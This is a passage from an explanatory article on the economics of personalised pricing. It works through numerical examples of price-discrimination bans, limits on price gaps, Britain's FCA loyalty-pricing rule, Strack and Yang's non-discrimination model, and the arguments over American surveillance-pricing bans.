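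When a firm publishes the conditions for a discount, customers can change their behaviour to qualify. Suppose a shop sends a coupon for coffee at 6 instead of 10 to anyone who has not bought coffee for two months. A regular customer who would pay 10 can buy elsewhere for two months and then use the coupon. The shop has to allow for this, just as a ride-hailing app has to allow for drivers who refuse low offers to appear choosy. A discount with simple published conditions therefore works partly like a screening menu. A complicated formula that customers cannot predict protects them less, even if every member agreed to it.

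### Going back to one price

If a ban does end personalised prices, people who were paying more than the new single price gain. People who were paying less either pay more or stop buying. In both field studies, more people would lose than gain from a ban, but buyers as a whole would still gain. In the Liftago simulation, a ban would eliminate about one trip in fifteen.

These results depend on low-value customers still getting an offer they can afford. In the earlier example of two groups with straight demand curves, suppose that at price p the first group buys 10 − p units and the second buys a − p, and that production costs nothing. With separate prices, the firm charges the first group 5 and the second a/2. With one price, it can sell to both groups at (10 + a)/4 or only to the first at 5.

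| Second group's demand | Price under a ban | Consumer surplus with separate prices | Consumer surplus under a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 − p | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| 4.2 − p | 3.55 | 14.7 | 21.0 |
| 4.1 − p | 5 | 14.6 | 12.5 |
| 4 − p | 5 | 14.5 | 12.5 |

The effect of a ban changes sharply at a ≈ 4.14. Just above that value, a ban gives the first group a large price cut. Just below it, the first group gains nothing and the firm stops selling to the second. The effect also depends on the groups' relative size. When the second group's demand is 4 − p, a ban leads the firm to drop that group if the two groups are the same size, but not if the second is more than 1.25 times as large as the first.

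Regulators rarely know demand curves this precisely, but a product's pricing history can help them predict whether a ban would exclude people. If a grocer has for decades sold bread at the same price to everyone, including poor customers, it will probably keep doing so under a ban. A new online service that has always used personalised prices has no such history, so there is more reason to worry that a ban would exclude some customers.

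When a ban on personalised prices causes people to lose access to a product, they lose surplus only if they were paying less than the most they were willing to pay. A firm that knew this maximum exactly would have charged it, but a firm with a rough estimate may have charged less. A ban on rough personalised prices can therefore hurt poor customers more than a ban on perfectly accurate ones, even though perfectly accurate prices are worse for buyers as a whole.

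Under a ban, a firm that sells different versions could go back to offering every buyer the same menu of versions and prices. This would restore the rent of buyers with high valuations, but the firm would again make the cheap version worse.

### Limiting the gap instead

A government could allow different prices but limit the gap between them. In *Price Discrimination with Fairness Constraints*, Cohen, Elmachtoub and Lei (2022) find that when demand is linear, a mild limit on the gap between groups' prices raises total surplus, but a strict one can reduce it below its level with no limit.

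The groups with demands of 10 − p and 4 − p show why:

| Largest gap allowed | Prices | Profit | Consumer surplus | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 and 2 | 29 | 14.5 | 43.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 and 2.5 | 28.5 | 16.25 | 44.75 |
| 1 | 4 and 3 | 27 | 18.5 | 45.5 |
| 0 | 5 for everyone | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

The firm sells 7 units in each of the first three cases. As the permitted price gap narrows, the first group buys more of these units and the second group buys fewer. The buyers who are added value the product more than those who drop out, so total surplus rises. But once the permitted gap falls below about 0.17, the firm earns more by charging the first group a price of 5 and selling nothing to the second.

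Even the mild limits hurt the low-value group, whose surplus falls from 2 without a limit to 1.1 with a gap of 2 and 0.5 with a gap of 1. A rule meant to make prices fairer can therefore raise consumer surplus and total surplus while hurting the customers who were paying least.

The result changes when the firm knows what each person would pay. *Regulatory Instruments for Fair Personalized Pricing* (Xu et al., 2022) examines limits on the difference or the ratio between a monopolist's highest and lowest personalised prices. It finds that, for several common distributions of demand, both limits shift surplus from the firm to consumers but reduce total surplus.

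In the market with values from 0 to 100, suppose personal prices can differ by at most g. The firm does best with prices between 50 − g/2 and 50 + g/2. People with values below this range do not buy, people within it pay their full value, and people above it pay the top price. Consumer surplus and lost surplus are each (100 − g)²/800, so when a tighter limit reduces the firm's profit, half of the reduction goes to buyers and half is lost. Even a mild limit cannot raise total surplus, because everyone already buys under perfect personal prices.

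The effect also depends on whether the limit applies to the ratio or the difference between the highest and lowest prices. If the top price can be at most twice the lowest, the firm charges between 40 and 80, earns 40 and leaves buyers a surplus of 2. If the difference can be at most 40, it charges between 30 and 70, earns 41 and leaves buyers a surplus of 4.5. Both sides do better under the limit on the difference. Under the limit on the ratio, raising the lowest price by 1 lets the firm raise the top price by 2 instead of 1, so it has more reason to raise the lowest price and lose its poorest customers.

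### Britain's rule for loyal insurance customers

Since January 2022, Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, has forbidden home and motor insurers to charge a renewing customer more than an equivalent new one. Insurers had often attracted people with a low first price and then raised it at each renewal. They can still charge more for a riskier driver or house.

The FCA estimated that 6 million policyholders were paying high margins in 2018, and that they would have saved £1.2 billion if they had paid the average price for their risk. Before the rule took effect, the FCA forecast that it would save consumers £4.2 billion over ten years. This forecast depends on how the FCA expected insurers to respond, so it is not evidence that the rule worked.

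If insurers are banned from charging renewing customers more than new ones, a fall in renewal prices would not show that customers as a group are better off. Suppose competing insurers spend £200 a year on each customer, have equal numbers of new and renewing customers, and break even by charging new customers £150 and renewing ones £250. Under the ban, both pay £200. Loyal customers save £50, but people who used to switch every year pay £50 more. Customers as a group gain only if the insurers' margins or costs also fall, for example because firms spend less on winning customers from each other.

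A single price is less likely to exclude people here than in most markets, because drivers are legally required to have insurance and few would drop it just because the introductory discount disappeared. The gain is harder to measure, because an evaluation has to track new customers' prices as well as renewals, and separate the effect of the rule from changes in the cost of claims.

### Equal prices for protected groups

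A firm can obey a ban on using race or gender and still charge one group more, because other data contain much the same information. Regulators therefore sometimes look at the prices each group faces. Strack and Yang (2025), in *Non-Discriminatory Personalized Pricing*, work out what a monopolist would do under a rule based on those prices.

In the model, the firm knows what each customer would pay, what each costs to serve, and which of two protected groups each belongs to. Among customers with the same cost, one group tends to be willing to pay more. The rule requires that, at each level of cost, both groups face the same distribution of prices. If a tenth of the men who cost 50 to serve see a price of 80, then a tenth of the women who cost 50 to serve must see that price too.

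The rule allows two people with the same value to pay different prices. Strack and Yang show that the firm's problem is equivalent to matching each customer in one group with a customer in the other and choosing one price for each pair. When the groups are the same size, the firm's best price for a pair is either the lower of the two values, at which both customers buy, or the higher value, at which only one buys.

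Suppose production is free and each group has three people. Values are 20, 40 and 60 in the low-value group and 50, 70 and 100 in the high-value group. The most profitable matching is:

| Low-value group | High-value group | Price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 100 | Only the person with a value of 100 buys, and gains nothing |
| 40 | 50 | 40 | Both buy, and the person with a value of 50 gains 10 |
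| 60 | 70 | 60 | Both buy, and the person with a value of 70 gains 10 |

Each group faces prices of 40, 60 and 100, so the firm complies. But everyone in the high-value group buys, while one person in the low-value group goes without. The firm gives up that sale so that it can charge the highest-value customer the full 100. Strack and Yang find the same pattern in general. People with the lowest values are priced out, those with middling values may keep a surplus, and those with the highest values pay their full value.

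A small shift in values can change which group gains. If the low-value group's values are 20, 60 and 80 instead, the firm matches 20 with 100, 60 with 50, and 80 with 70, and charges these pairs 100, 50 and 70. Two people in the low-value group then gain 10 each, and the high-value group gains nothing. The firm also tailors prices more closely to a group, and takes more of its surplus, as that group becomes a larger share of customers.

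A stricter rule can hurt the low-value group. Suppose the rule also requires both groups to buy equally often and to pay the same distribution of prices when they buy. In the second example, the firm then charges 20, 60 and 80, and everyone buys. The high-value group's surplus rises from zero to 60, while the low-value group's falls from 20 to zero. Strack and Yang prove that the stricter rule shifts surplus in this direction in their model. But the high-value group need not be rich, since its members may be willing to pay more because they have worse alternatives.

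Neither rule does much to protect buyers as a whole in this example. The product is worth 380 in total to the six people. Under the ordinary equal-prices rule, the firm earns 340 and buyers keep 20. With a single price, it would charge 50, earn 250 and leave buyers 110. If the aim is to let buyers keep more, a ban on discrimination between groups is therefore a poor substitute for a limit on personalised prices, although it may still be justified as protection against discrimination.

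Enforcement also requires the regulator to know what it costs to serve each customer. This is possible in lending, where costs depend largely on default risk, which lenders already estimate. Strack and Yang note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau opened 32 fair-lending investigations in 2022.

### The dispute over the American bans

Supporters of the bans object to the practice itself as well as to its effect on prices. In its testimony for the New York City bill, EPIC (2026) argues that exploiting people's personal information to set prices is unfair and that the city should ban it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation also supports a ban. *Yes to California's Bill to Ban Surveillance Pricing* (Schwartz, 2026) presents surveillance pricing as one result of companies' growing collection of data. Evidence that most customers would pay less under personalised prices does not answer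 this objection, because people can reasonably dislike being profiled even when it gets them a discount.

George Slover of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Smalley that shoppers are losing an advantage they had when "the consumer is essentially anonymous". Economists call that advantage the information rent.

EPIC also claims in *NJ Governor Signs Grocery Surveillance Pricing Ban with Private Right of Action* (2026) that surveillance pricing hurts affordability and makes discounts worse. The field studies, which cover business subscriptions and taxi rides, support this for buyers as a group but not for most individual buyers. No comparable study of personalised grocery prices has measured what shoppers would gain from a ban.

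Business groups mostly defend discounts. Business Council of New York State (2026) objected that an earlier version of the state bill would forbid a shop from emailing a 10% discount to a shopper who had left a coat in an online basket. The amended version would still forbid a discount for that shopper alone based on browsing history, but the shop could advertise a discount open to everyone.

An emailed discount helps a reluctant shopper only if the shop does not raise the list price to offset it. Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports objects to the industry's proposal to ban only personalised price increases because, she told GeekWire, it would give retailers a reason to "inflate the list price" and then tailor discounts to what each person would pay.

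New Jersey business groups warned that a ban could raise baseline prices as well as reduce discounts (Redmond (2026), in *Proposed NJ surveillance pricing ban gets mixed feedback*). In the loyalty example, however, the list price falls from 67 to 50 when the coupons end. The losers are members who were buying with coupons for less than 50. A business group may therefore be right that many customers would pay more, even if the list price falls.

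Seattle council staff were more cautious than either side. In a memo quoted by GeekWire, they found it "difficult to ascertain" whether limits on discounts would raise consumers' costs overall, since firms can use the same data to raise prices. Grocers also complained that the draft would let shops base discounts on purchase history only for loyalty members. A delivery company that charges for membership might then offer its best prices only to people who can afford the fee.

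People also disagree about who should enforce the bans. Gedye argues that public agencies can bring only a limited number of cases, so firms will comply more carefully if customers can sue. Careful compliance matters because shoppers can rarely detect personalised pricing. Maryland's attorney general estimated that enforcing the state's law would require another lawyer and a technologist, at about $325,000 a year. Seattle's staff doubted that the city attorney had the capacity to analyse large amounts of pricing data.

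Trade groups reply that the threat of lawsuits will make firms abandon even legal discounts. Seattle's August draft capped civil penalties in a collective case at $1 million, but a grocer's representative objected that shoppers could seek damages over a product they had not bought. In *Partnership Testimony on Surveillance Pricing*, the Partnership for New York City, a business group, notes that the city and state bills define permitted discounts differently. It expects firms to drop all pricing based on data rather than risk penalties under both.

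If firms did that, shoppers would lose discounts that neither law forbids. But the main thing keeping the list price high would also be gone, because a shop that can no longer use coupons to keep reluctant customers has to charge everyone a price low enough to keep them.
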